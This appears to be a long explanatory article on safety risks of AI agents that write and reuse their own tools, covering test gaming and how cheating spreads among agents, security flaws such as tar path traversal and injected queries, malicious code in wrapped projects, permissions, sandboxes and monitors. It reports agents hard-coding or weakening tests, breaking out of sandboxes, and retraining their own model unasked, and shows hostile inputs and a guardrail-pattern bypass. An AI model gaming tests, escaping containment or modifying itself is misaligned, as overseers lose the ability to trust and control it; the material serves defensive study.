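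In teams, agents could read what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Agents also copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. An agent that opens its own library is in the same situation.

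Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An agent that reviewed the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A likely reason is that every correct solution failed the faulty test, so the rejected cheat was still the only example of code that passed it.

Vaid studied short programming problems with a faulty test, not agents that build and keep tools. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which cheating spread through something like a tool library. The agents were proving mathematical theorems, and the platform automatically saved every proof that its checker accepted to a shared library. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the statement trivially true. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs while looking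 for good techniques in the library, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Starting a new session may limit the spread of cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A new session may not help as much with a tool library, which passes on code rather than notes, because agents in the team experiments copied code.

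### Remedies and what gets past them

Gaming does the most damage when tests are good. Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 tools are faulty, and that the agent games half of the tests that expose a fault. If the tests would otherwise detect only 25% of the faulty tools, gaming lets through another 50, and the faulty share of passing tools rises from 33% to 37%. If the tests would otherwise detect all the faulty tools, gaming lets through 200, and the share rises from zero to 25%. A team that has written a proper specification therefore has the most reason to protect its tests.

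Each form of gaming has a fairly simple remedy, and each remedy leaves a gap.

| Form | Remedy | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding expected answers | Held-out tests | Faults that the held-out tests don't trigger either |
| Weakening or deleting tests | Read-only tests | Hard-coding, and tests that were weak from the start |
| Hiding errors behind plausible values | A separate test writer | Failures that the tester doesn't think of causing |
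| Reporting tests that never ran | Results recorded by the system that runs the tests | A real pass on a poor test |

Held-out tests work because an agent can't hard-code an answer to a question it hasn't seen. Random inputs checked against a general property, such as the sign reversal for `median`, offer similar protection. This protection weakens if the agent learns the outcome after each attempt and keeps revising. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that adding held-out tests to a language model's judgement did very little to improve detection of reward hacking, perhaps because code with an honest mistake also fails them. An agent deciding whether to save a tool doesn't need to tell hacks from mistakes, since it should reject the tool in both cases.

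If an agent writes its own tests, making them read-only prevents it from correcting a wrong expected value. The system could lock the tests before the agent writes the function, but let the agent dispute a test. A person or a second model would then compare the disputed value with the specification. The results for GPT-5 and o3 suggest that some models will use this option rather than cheat.

A separate test writer can create failures on purpose, for instance by disconnecting the order database and checking that the tool returns an error instead of zero days. A new session of the same model may share the first session's misunderstandings and so miss its honest mistakes, but it seems to be better at recognising gaming. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed, and it caught all but one of the cheats. A line of code that names a particular test input is easier to spot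 than a wrong rule for lists of even length, which looks like ordinary code.

This advantage shrinks as the code grows. Two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the large projects. In one case, the agent was supposed to replace outdated setting names but gave the outdated name priority, because the altered test required it. The agent justified this as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. Most tools that agents write for themselves are short functions, so review should work relatively well for them.

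The last remedy takes the least effort. The system, not the agent, restores the original test file, runs it on the finished function, and stores the output with the tool. An agent can still write that all tests passed, but the system relies on the stored output instead. The agent must not be able to edit the test file, the program that runs it, or the stored output, or it could tamper with the record as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did with the markers.

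## Security flaws that ordinary tests miss

A tool can pass every test without cheating and still be unsafe to use. Ordinary tests check that a function does what the user wanted when given harmless inputs. A security flaw is usually something extra the function does, such as overwriting a file or revealing a password, and it often appears only when someone crafts an input to trigger it.

Passing many tests is weak evidence that a tool has no such flaws, because the bounds on its error rate assume random inputs. A tool that fails on one ordinary input in a million will pass 299 random tests 99.97% of the time, and its users may never notice the fault. But an attacker can deliberately send the input that triggers it every time.

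### Unpacking an archive

A tar archive is a single file that holds many others, each stored with a path for where it belongs. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, asked agents to extract such an archive into a given folder. An agent might write this tool for the job:

```python
import tarfile

def extract_archive(path, target):
    """Extract a tar archive into the target folder."""
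    with tarfile.open(path) as archive:
        archive.extractall(target)
```

An ordinary test packs a file called `report.txt`, runs the tool and checks that the file arrived in the target folder. The tool passes, and the agent saves it.

Later, a user asks the agent to unpack an archive from the internet, and one of its entries is named `../notes.txt`. The two dots stand for the folder above. If the target is `/home/ana/work`, the entry's full path is `/home/ana/work/../notes.txt`, which means `/home/ana/notes.txt`. On older versions of Python, the tool writes the file there and replaces any notes Ana already had. An attacker could also replace a script that runs when Ana logs in with their own code.

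The tool lacks a check that works out where each entry would end up and refuses any that would land outside the target:

```python
import os

def is_inside(target, name):
    root = os.path.realpath(target)
    full = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
    return os.path.commonpath([root, full]) == root
```

This check is easy to get wrong. If the function ended with `full.startswith(root)`, an archive could still write into a neighbouring folder, because `/home/ana/work-old/notes.txt` also starts with `/home/ana/work`. Even the correct version has to run again just before the tool extracts each entry, because an archive can first create a link to another folder and then write through it.

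The following test would expose the flaw. It builds a hostile archive, runs the tool and checks that nothing has appeared outside the target. (The testing program pytest supplies `tmp_path`, an empty temporary folder.)

```python
import io
import tarfile

def test_entry_outside_target(tmp_path):
    target = tmp_path / "out"
    target.mkdir()
    bad = tmp_path / "bad.tar"
    with tarfile.open(bad, "w") as archive:
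        entry = tarfile.TarInfo("../escaped.txt")
        entry.size = 1
        archive.addfile(entry, io.BytesIO(b"x"))
    try:
        extract_archive(bad, target)
    except tarfile.TarError:
        pass                      # refusing the archive is fine
    assert not (tmp_path / "escaped.txt").exists()
```

The expected result is easy to get right here, unlike in the median example, because "no file may appear outside the target folder" holds for every archive. The hard part is thinking of an archive that could make the tool break this rule, and a model that thought of one would probably have written a safer tool to begin with.

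The agent's tool, with no change to its code, passes this test on Python 3.14 and fails it on 3.13. According to Python's *tarfile* documentation, version 3.14 made a filter called `data` the default for extraction. The filter rejects any entry that would land outside the target and raises an error. Earlier versions extract each entry wherever the archive specifies unless the programmer asks for the filter, which Python added in version 3.12 and in security updates to some older versions. Writing `archive.extractall(target, filter="data")` turns on the filter in any version that has it.

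The same documentation warns that no filter blocks every dangerous feature, and that nobody should extract an untrusted archive without inspecting it first. For example, the filter doesn't limit the size of the extracted data, so a small archive could fill the disk.

The filter itself has also had flaws. In early June 2026, Coopersmith (2026), in *[CVE-2026-7774] Cpython*, passed on a warning that crafted archives could get past the filter and write outside the target. The official record listed every version before 3.15.0 as affected. Later that month, Python's *[CVE-2026-11940] tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory* (2026) announced a more serious flaw left by an incomplete repair from 2025. The filter checked a link at one place in the folder tree, but Python then recreated the link at another, where it pointed outside the target.

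### How often agents made or used unsafe tools

The archive request was one of 25 cases in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. Each case targeted a different type of vulnerability from CWEval, a set of coding tasks with security tests, and paired two similar tasks. The first was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second required the same ability in a situation where security mattered, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious path.

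The study tested eight models. Their instructions promised a reward for creating helpful tools and $1,000,000 for a correct answer, but didn't mention security. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the runs. It read a record of each run, along with examples of vulnerable code for that case, and decided whether the agent had handled the second task safely. If not, it decided whether the saved tool was flawed or the agent had used a sound tool unsafely.

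The table converts the published percentages into numbers of cases, out of 25 for each model.

| Model | Unsafe cases | Flawed tool | Unsafe use of a sound tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 6 | 8 |
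| All, out of 200 | 131 (65.5%) | 69 (34.5%) | 62 (31%) |

The unsafe rate therefore ranged from 56% to 76% and averaged 65.5%. The 76% rate was for the worst model and includes cases where the tool itself was sound, so the paper's introduction is wrong to say that agents created and reused potentially vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases. Flawed tools accounted for 34.5% of cases on average and 48% at most.

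Shao and colleagues chose every case because it invites a particular flaw, so even the correct average doesn't mean that two-thirds of self-written tools are insecure. Most everyday tools, such as a median function, give an attacker much less to work with. "Unsafe" also means that the judge found a weakness in the record, not that an attack succeeded.

The experiment is also too small to rank the models. GPT-4o had five more unsafe cases than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence of a real difference would be strongest if GPT-4o failed every case that Gemini failed, plus five more. Even then, two equally safe models would produce a split at least that lopsided about 6% of the time. A large gap is also more likely when the comparison picks out the best and worst of eight models.

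The judge's errors could matter as much. Human experts rechecked all the cases for two models, and their agreement with the judge, corrected for chance, was 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Qwen3-235B, where 1 is perfect. If the experts labelled each case either safe or unsafe, the GPT-4o figure is possible only if they found 16 unsafe cases and the judge flagged those 16 plus three others. GPT-4o's share of unsafe cases would then be 64%, in the middle of the table.

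All eight models are now old, and Python 3.14 blocks the simplest version of the archive attack by default. Newer models may do much better, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out, preferably with many more cases and with real attacks instead of a judge.

### Sound tools in the wrong place

As the last column of the table shows, the judge did not blame the tool in 131 of the 200 runs, yet 62 of those runs (47%) were unsafe. Even a perfect check of each tool's code would therefore have left many runs unsafe. The share of unsafe runs would have fallen from 65.5% to 31% if agents had always used the corrected tools safely, and only to 47% if they had misused them as often as the other tools.

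In one of the paper's extra examples, a user asks an agent to remove personal details from a customer database, which always has one column for names and one for phone numbers. The agent writes a tool that removes a fixed list of personal details. Later, another user wants to remove personal details from medical records before passing them to a commercial team. The agent reuses the tool, which leaves in each patient's age and postal code. Together, these can be enough to identify someone.

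No test based on the first request would have caught this, because the tool fulfilled that request. Whether the tool is safe depends on the data and on who will see the result, and both changed between the two tasks.

Other examples in the paper follow the same pattern. In one, the agent first shares a poster for a public event through a public link, then has to share a draft financial report with a company's board. If it reused the link-sharing tool, anyone with the link could open the report. In another, the agent first makes a test folder identical to a development folder, then has to update one settings file in a live system. If it reused the tool from the first task with a source folder that holds only the new file, it could delete all the other settings.

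It isn't always clear whether a tool is flawed or is being used unsafely. In one published run, an agent wrote a function to check whether a web address belongs to a given domain. The function only tested whether the address ended with the domain's name, so for `example.com` it correctly accepted `shop.example.com` but also accepted `www.malicious_example.com`, which belongs to someone else. This is an ordinary bug if the function is used to sort bookmarks, but the second task used it to decide where to redirect visitors, which could send them to an attacker's site.

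### Tools built from other people's code

Some agents make tools by wrapping existing projects from the internet, as ToolMaker does with scientific code. Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would notice malicious code hidden in such projects. They had a model insert harmful code into eight popular projects, including the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which produced 371 malicious samples. The model's instructions suggested disguising the code as logging or caching and making it run only under certain conditions.

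Six models then received the text of each project and had to package it as a tool. Qwen3-235B refused most often, 27 times in 371 (7.28%). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused once. Tests of the finished tool's normal features would probably have passed too, because the original project still worked and the harmful code could stay dormant.

These very low rates are partly due to the instructions, which told the models to rely mainly on the project's introductory README file and to use the code only for reference and checking. The scoring was generous, though, because it counted any sign that the model had noticed a security problem or had designed the tool with security in mind, so there may have been even fewer outright refusals.

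When Shao and colleagues told the models to assess the project's safety first and refuse if it was unsafe, the refusal rate rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding that instruction takes almost no effort, so it is well worth doing. But these two models still failed to refuse nearly a third of the malicious projects, and a weaker model, Qwen2.5-72B, improved much less. Every project in the test was malicious, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how many harmless projects the instruction would lead an agent to reject.

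Outside code also enters through packages, the libraries that Python downloads by name. In this experiment, each new tool came with a list of the packages it required. A model can invent a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the agent finds another way. But anyone can publish a package under an unused name, so an attacker can guess a name that models tend to invent and register it. The installation then succeeds, and the package can run its own code immediately.

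A tool that imports a fake package may still pass its tests if the package also does what its name suggests. Someone who reviews only the tool's code will see no sign of the problem except the import line. Letting the agent install only packages that a person has approved prevents this, although an approved package can still have flaws.

### Safety tools with flaws of their own

Asking a model to write secure code doesn't reliably produce it, even when the code's whole purpose is safety. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system whose agents write small Python functions to check another agent's actions before it takes them. Each function receives the user's request and the planned action, and returns "true" if it detects a risk. EVOLVE saves these functions and merges similar ones.

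The models were instructed to write functions that avoided ten types of vulnerability from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Even so, over 20% of the first drafts from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o contained at least one of the ten. Among GPT-4o's tools for smart devices, the share was 50%. In one case, a user wanted to share an analysis of genetic data with a doctor, and the function that EVOLVE wrote to protect such data copied sensitive information into a log file.

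EVOLVE therefore has a model audit each function against the same ten types. If the model finds a problem, it repairs the function and checks it again, up to three times. EVOLVE discards any function that still fails. The share of tools with vulnerabilities fell from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming tools and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance tools.

A model judged these results too, so Yang and colleagues had four security researchers inspect samples from three benchmarks without seeing the model's verdicts. The table shows totals across the three samples.

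| | First drafts | After audit and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tools inspected | 360 | 360 |
| Vulnerable, according to the researchers | 86 | 26 |
| Vulnerable, according to the model | 89 | 25 |
| Flagged only by the researchers | 12 | 6 |
| Flagged only by the model | 15 | 5 |

By the researchers' count, the share of vulnerable tools fell from 24% to 7%. The model flagged 74 of the 86 vulnerable first drafts (86%) and wrongly flagged about 5% of the sound ones. If EVOLVE then discards the 25 repaired tools that the model still flagged, 335 remain, and the researchers found six of those (1.8%) vulnerable.

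This is far better than the 14% to 25% of hard faults that model-written tests caught in the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, but the two tasks are very different. An auditor can often recognise a known type of vulnerability by its form, such as a database query that includes the user's text unchanged, without knowing the function's correct output.

The audit's main weakness is that its list has only ten types of flaw. The researchers used the same ten types as the model, so the 86% doesn't cover any others. Writing files outside a target folder isn't on the list, so an auditor would have to notice the archive tool's flaw without a prompt. An auditor is more likely to catch the domain checker's flaw, because redirecting visitors to an untrusted site is on the list. One of the ten types, writing beyond the end of a block of memory, hardly ever arises in ordinary Python code.

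A safety tool can also be free of all ten and still be easy to get around. One of EVOLVE's published functions searches the planned action for phrases such as "bypass security". Its search pattern allows spaces and punctuation between the two words but no letters, so "bypass the security check" doesn't match.

EVOLVE's tools seem useful despite their flaws. GPT-4o was asked to judge whether an agent's behaviour was safe in 252 cases. It was correct in 62.7% of them on its own and in 78.2% with the saved tools. But the system had built those tools while working through the same cases, so the gain on new cases may be smaller.

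### Scanning the code before saving it

Static analysis means examining code without running it, usually with a program that applies fixed rules. A rule could flag every call to `extractall` that doesn't specify a filter, which would catch the flaw in the archive tool before anyone gives it a hostile archive. Other rules can find passwords written into the code or commands built from a user's text. The great advantage of these rules over tests written by the model that wrote the tool is that they don't depend on what the model thought of.

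Fixed rules also produce false alarms and miss anything they don't describe. The `extractall` rule would flag code that runs only on Python 3.14, where the default is already safer. Another of EVOLVE's published functions parses Python code and flags any program that imports the `os` module. That module can run system commands, but programmers also use it to join folder names, as the `is_inside` function does. No general rule can flag the domain checker's mistake without raising many false alarms, because programmers often have good reason to test how a piece of text ends.

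Shao and colleagues recommend scanning every new tool before saving it, but they didn't test this. EVOLVE's results are the closest evidence, although its auditor is a language model that reads the code, not a program with fixed rules. A scanner also has to cover the route by which new tools arrive. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that the scanner in Hermes, one of the frameworks they studied, blocked only one of 40 attacks that used the agent's ability to change itself.

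### Testing with hostile inputs

The table gives a friendly and a hostile input for four tools, with a rule that should hold in the hostile case.

| Tool | Friendly input | Hostile input | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacks archives | An entry named `report.txt` | An entry named `../escaped.txt` | No file appears outside the target |
| Checks a web address against `example.com` | `shop.example.com` | `malicious-example.com` | The tool rejects the address |
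| Looks up an order by its number | `1042` | `1042 OR 1=1` | The tool returns at most one order |
| Removes personal details | Customer records | Medical records | No identifying details remain |

If the order tool pastes its input straight into a database query, the text `OR 1=1` makes the search condition true for every order, and the tool returns them all. An agent can reuse tests for attacks like this on any tool that does the same kind of job. For example, a person could write one set of tests for archive tools, and the agent would run it on every archive tool it makes without having to think of the attacks itself.

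Neither Shao and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured how many security flaws such tests catch. Haeri and Ghelichi offer indirect evidence. Their tester caught far more ordinary faults once they told it to try invalid and boundary inputs, so models can evidently write more demanding tests when asked. But those tests may still miss attacks that use valid inputs, such as the file name `../escaped.txt`.

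Testing one hostile input per flaw isn't enough either. In June 2025, Python's developers announced five flaws in its tar module and offered a short check for people who couldn't update right away. The check was supposed to reject links whose path contains `..`. It separates only the last part of the path from the rest, and rejects the link if either piece is exactly `..`. It therefore rejects `../secret`, which splits into `..` and `secret`, but accepts `../../secret`, which splits into `../..` and `secret`. A test that used only the first path would have made the check look reliable. The check also skips symbolic links, one of the two kinds of link that an archive can contain.

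### Checking again when the agent reuses a tool

Scans and hostile inputs can show that a tool's code is sound, but not that the tool suits a task nobody has requested yet. Shao and colleagues therefore suggest having a second model review each reuse in its new context. They didn't test this, although their results suggest that nearly half of the unsafe runs came from how agents used a tool.

Another experiment in their paper offers some indirect support. They gave agents records of past conversations, such as ones in which customers gave high ratings after a refund. Some agents then issued refunds to customers who had only asked about the exchange policy. Reminding the agents to treat the records as reference material and decide for themselves lowered the average rate of such bad decisions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

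Reviewing a tool when it is reused would probably work better with specific assumptions to check. When the agent saves the tool for personal details, it could record that the data has only customer columns and that the results stay inside the company. For the archive tool, it could record that the archives came from a trusted source and that the tests ran on Python 3.14. An agent or a reviewer could then compare each assumption with the new task, which is easier than judging from scratch whether the tool is safe.

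The agent should also repeat the security tests even when the task hasn't changed. The median of [1, 2, 3, 4] will always be 2.5, but an archive tool that passed every known security test in May 2026 could fail a new one in June with no change to its code, after researchers had published two more ways around Python's filter. The owner needs a record of each tool's packages and Python version to find out which tools a new warning affects.

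## Permissions and containment for agents that extend themselves

A tool can be correct and free of security flaws and still let an agent do something its owner never agreed to. Owners often try to prevent this with a list of approved tools, which works as long as each tool does one fixed thing but fails once the agent can write and run its own code.

### Why a list of tools doesn't limit the agent

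Suppose an agent's list of permitted tools has two entries. `read_report` returns the text of a company report, and `run_python` runs any Python code the agent supplies. Each time the agent calls a tool, the surrounding system checks that the tool's name is on the list, but it doesn't check what the code passed to `run_python` does. What that code may do depends on the account and environment it runs in. If the account may delete files and connect to the internet, so may any code the agent writes.

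This agent is therefore limited by the permissions of its process, and hardly at all by its list of tools. Saving a function as a tool doesn't let it do anything new, because it could already have run the same code as a throwaway script.

A tool can gain permissions when a system writes it in one place and runs it in another. An agent might write and test a function in a sandbox without network access, then save it to a server that holds the company's passwords. The function can do things on the server that it couldn't do in the sandbox, so saving it there is the step that most needs someone's approval.

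### From reading reports to sending them

Say an owner approves an agent with these two tools to read sales reports and summarise them. A user asks it to send the July report to Ana. The agent has no tool for this, so it writes one:

```python
import smtplib
from email.message import EmailMessage

def send_report(name: str, recipient: str) -> None:
    """Email a report to the given address."""
    message = EmailMessage()
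    message["Subject"] = name
    message["From"] = "agent@example.com"
    message["To"] = recipient
    message.set_content(read_report(name))
    with smtplib.SMTP("mail.example.com") as server:
        server.send_message(message)
```

The agent's unit test replaces the mail server with a fake one and checks that the message has the right text and address. The test passes because the function works. But the owner approved an agent that reads reports, and this one can now send them to anyone. A later request might contain the wrong address. In an attack called prompt injection, someone could also hide an instruction in a report telling the agent to send copies to an outside address, and the agent might follow it.

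| Limit | Does it stop the email? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The original list of tools | No | The agent uses `run_python`, which is on the list |
| Unit tests | No | The function does what the agent meant it to do |
| A network rule that allows only the report store | Yes | The process can't connect to the mail server |
| Narrow credentials | Usually | Most mail servers refuse a sender that can't log in |
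| Approval of every new tool | Only if the code can't run before approval | A person can see that the tool sends reports, and refuse it |

Some company mail servers accept messages from any machine on the internal network. The function above never logs in, so it would work with such a server even if the agent had no mail password. The network rule would stop it, but if the report store accepts uploads and outsiders can read some of its folders, the agent could still expose a report by copying it to one of those folders. A read-only credential for the store would prevent this.

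Approval can also come too late, because an agent that has to ask before saving `send_report` may already have run it as a test or to answer the first request. Approval before saving only controls what enters the library. The network rule and the credentials limit what any code can do, whether or not it is saved.

If the owner decides that sending reports is useful after all, it is safer to provide a separate mail service that holds the password and sends only to company addresses. The agent's code can use this service to send a report, but it never gets the password and can't change the rule about addresses.

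### Sandboxes, and why tests need them too

A sandbox for an agent's code should start with no access and allow only what the task requires. It also needs limits on time and memory, in case the code never finishes. Each run should use a clean copy of the sandbox, so that one tool can't leave files behind for the next.

The owner then has to test the sandbox itself. A small program inside it can try to open an outside website and read a forbidden file, and both attempts should fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run without such a check. Anthropic and an outside partner believed the test machines had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped.

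Unit tests should also run in a sandbox, because running a test runs the code. If the test of `send_report` used the real mail server, it would send a real email. A test of a tool that deletes old files could delete real ones if the agent got the folder's name wrong. When a test imports a tool's file, Python executes every statement in that file that isn't inside a function. This happens before the first test starts, so harmful code can do damage even if the tool then fails every test.

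A developer's blog post, *It Rewrote Itself* (2026), describes an agent inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps its programs apart from the real one) that changed its own source code and wrote 63 lines of tests. A second agent, running outside the virtual machine, fetched the change, ran 236 tests, asked a language model to review the new code and accepted it. This took 56 seconds, and no human touched a file. Using a second agent to run the tests is sensible, since the first one can't fake the results. But unless the second agent had a sandbox of its own, its tests ran the new code without containment before anything had approved it.

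### What should happen before a tool is saved

After the tests, the system needs enough information to decide whether to keep the tool and what the tool may do. A record for `send_report` could look like this:

```
tool:         send_report, version 1
needs:        report store (read), mail service (send)
recipients:   company addresses only
written by:   model and version, 3 December 2026
request:      "Send the July report to Ana"
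outside code: none
depends on:   read_report, version 4
tests:        run by the system, in a sandbox
expected
values from:  the owner's rule on recipients
approved by:  owner of the report store
```

The "needs" line is useful only if the system runs the tool with the permissions listed there and no others. If the agent leaves out a permission the tool needs, the tool then fails instead of using access that nobody approved. The line also helps a reviewer spot unnecessary permissions, such as internet access for a function that computes a median.

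The lines about origin supply some of the information that people normally have about software. A published package has a named author, a history and other users who report problems, but self-written tools, as Lin and colleagues point out, lack this outside information. If the record also lists the web pages that the agent read while writing the tool, and one later turns out to be malicious, the owner can find every tool it may have influenced.

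The tests should be independent, meaning that their expected results don't come from the model that wrote the code. Here, the owner's rule clearly implies that a report addressed to an outsider must not be sent, so a test can check for that.

Review should depend on what the tool could damage. A median function with no access to files, networks or credentials can enter the library after automatic tests. A second model should also review a tool that reads customer data, and a person should approve one that sends messages or deletes records. Sending every tool to a person may work less well, because someone who approves dozens of harmless functions a day will probably stop reading them. A tool's permissions don't capture all of its risk, however. A faulty median function with no access to files could still cost a company a lot of money if another program used its results to set prices.

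Finally, the owner needs a way to withdraw the tool, which includes blocking it, finding the tools that depend on it, and checking the log for past results that may be wrong. The owner should also cancel any credential the tool used. This removes the access the credential gave, even if the agent has kept a copy of the code elsewhere or writes it again.

#### A limit on mistakes over time

Even a good check will let some bad changes through if the agent proposes enough of them. Suppose a check accepts 1% of harmful changes. If an agent proposes 100 harmful changes and the check's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

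*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes a system that controls the total instead. It leaves the underlying language model unchanged and lets the agent modify only a small add-on to it and the surrounding software. Every change must pass a statistical check, which issues an auditable certificate and counts against a fixed error budget. "Anytime-valid" means that the guarantee still holds if the system checks the results repeatedly and stops at any point, which would invalidate an ordinary statistical test.

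A simple way to keep an error budget of 5% is to allow a 2.5% risk of wrongly accepting the first change, then halve the allowed risk for each later change. The total never exceeds 5%, but each change needs more testing than the last. To show that its error rate is below 5%, a tool would have to pass 72 random tests in a row for the first change and 194 for the tenth. The budget limits the risk that a bad tool passes by chance, but it doesn't protect against a misunderstanding shared by the code and the tests.

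### Checks while the agent is working

A tool that was harmless when the agent saved it can do harm in a later task, so some systems also check actions just before they happen. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system for agent skills. It uses hooks, points in an agent's loop where outside code can inspect the next action and hold it back.

SkillSentry has a model turn a skill's written instructions into a list of steps and note which steps must come before others. A model then compares records of successful and failed runs, and adds advice and warnings to each step. When the agent reaches a step, it receives the advice for that step. If it tries to skip ahead, SkillSentry blocks the action and tells it what is missing. If the action resembles one that led to a failure, SkillSentry blocks it once and explains why, but allows it if the agent tries again. It also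 won't let the agent finish until all the required steps are done.

In one of the paper's examples, a skill for analysing economic data specified a smoothing value of 1600 for quarterly figures. The agent had this instruction but used 100, the value for annual figures, and got the wrong correlation without causing a crash.

Lu and colleagues tested SkillSentry on 15 skills with four combinations of agent and model. Average success on unseen requests rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, and the results varied less from run to run. The test included only skills that every combination could carry out at least once in five attempts, so the gain applies to agents that can do the task but do it unreliably. SkillSentry also learned from runs that a benchmark's checking programs had labelled as successes or failures, and an agent that judged its own runs might learn the wrong lessons.

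The system is designed for reliability, and several of its design choices would be wrong for security. If an agent repeats a risky action, the system allows it. The system also allows actions that match nothing in the records, which may well include using a tool the agent has just written. If the checker fails, the action goes ahead so that work isn't interrupted. For `send_report`, it would be safer to refuse an unapproved recipient every time and to send nothing if the check fails to run. These rules will sometimes block legitimate work, but that is reasonable for actions that nobody can undo.

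### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Developers usually evaluate an agent's safety before they release it. If the agent then adds to its own tools, users may end up with a version nobody has evaluated. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, so this is becoming a practical problem.

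Lin and colleagues describe an agent's state after *t* rounds of change as

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where M is the model, C is its instructions and memory, T is its tools, and W is the way the parts fit together. An evaluation before release examines θ₀. For an agent that writes tools, T changes even if the other three stay the same.

Changing an agent's tools can greatly change what it can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents more than doubled their best benchmark score by rewriting their own code and tools, so an evaluation of the first agent would have badly underestimated the last one's abilities.

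Testing every possible library in advance isn't feasible either. Twenty saved tools form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, and some problems appear only when tools are used together. `read_report` is harmless alone, and so is a general tool for sending email, but an agent with both can leak a report.

Evaluators can observe much of what an agent could do after release if they let it run code, give it all the access it will have then, and allow enough time for it to build tools. The results remain informative as long as the permissions and the model stay the same. When the owner adds a credential or opens a network connection, the relevant tests should run again. It also makes sense to test copies of tool libraries that agents have built over months of real work, because a short evaluation won't reproduce them.

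Evaluators can learn from fixed permissions what an agent can reach, but not how it will tend to behave. For example, an agent might never send reports when doing so takes 12 lines of new code, but send them routinely once `send_report` is in its library. Sengupta also points out that a self-evolving agent helps produce the data and the evaluator used to judge it. Most statistical guarantees assume that both are independent of the system being tested. Developers can at least keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach.

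### What has happened so far

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers intended. As far as the companies have reported, none of these incidents involved a library of self-written tools, so they are mainly evidence about permissions and containment.

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September by the AI security company Irregular, describes a controlled experiment in which one model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the application work. Although nobody had mentioned training, the agent retrained the shared model and deployed the new version. Future copies of the agent would also run on that version.

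Although the agent changed its model rather than its tools, the experiment illustrates the same gap between instructions and permissions. The agent had access to the model, the training software and the means to install a replacement, and its instructions specified only the desired result. Agents were less likely to choose retraining when there was a clear fix within the application. Irregular also showed that such retraining could remove a learned refusal and could leave sensitive information in the model that it might later reproduce. Irregular recommends that owners decide separately whether an agent may change the model and whether the changed model may be put into use.

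Anthropic has also tested whether its models break out of sandboxes. The company reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to do so in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). These tests concern containment, not tool-making. An agent's owner still needs a secure sandbox, because a model that is less likely to escape can still do so.

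The most serious events happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the models ran without some of their usual safeguards. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

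Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic could initially contact had not noticed the access. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. In all four, the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the test environment. One model wrote and published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran. Although the model wrote this code itself, it did so for the test and did not keep the code as a tool for later tasks.

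In its *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes its greater uncertainty to the incidents.

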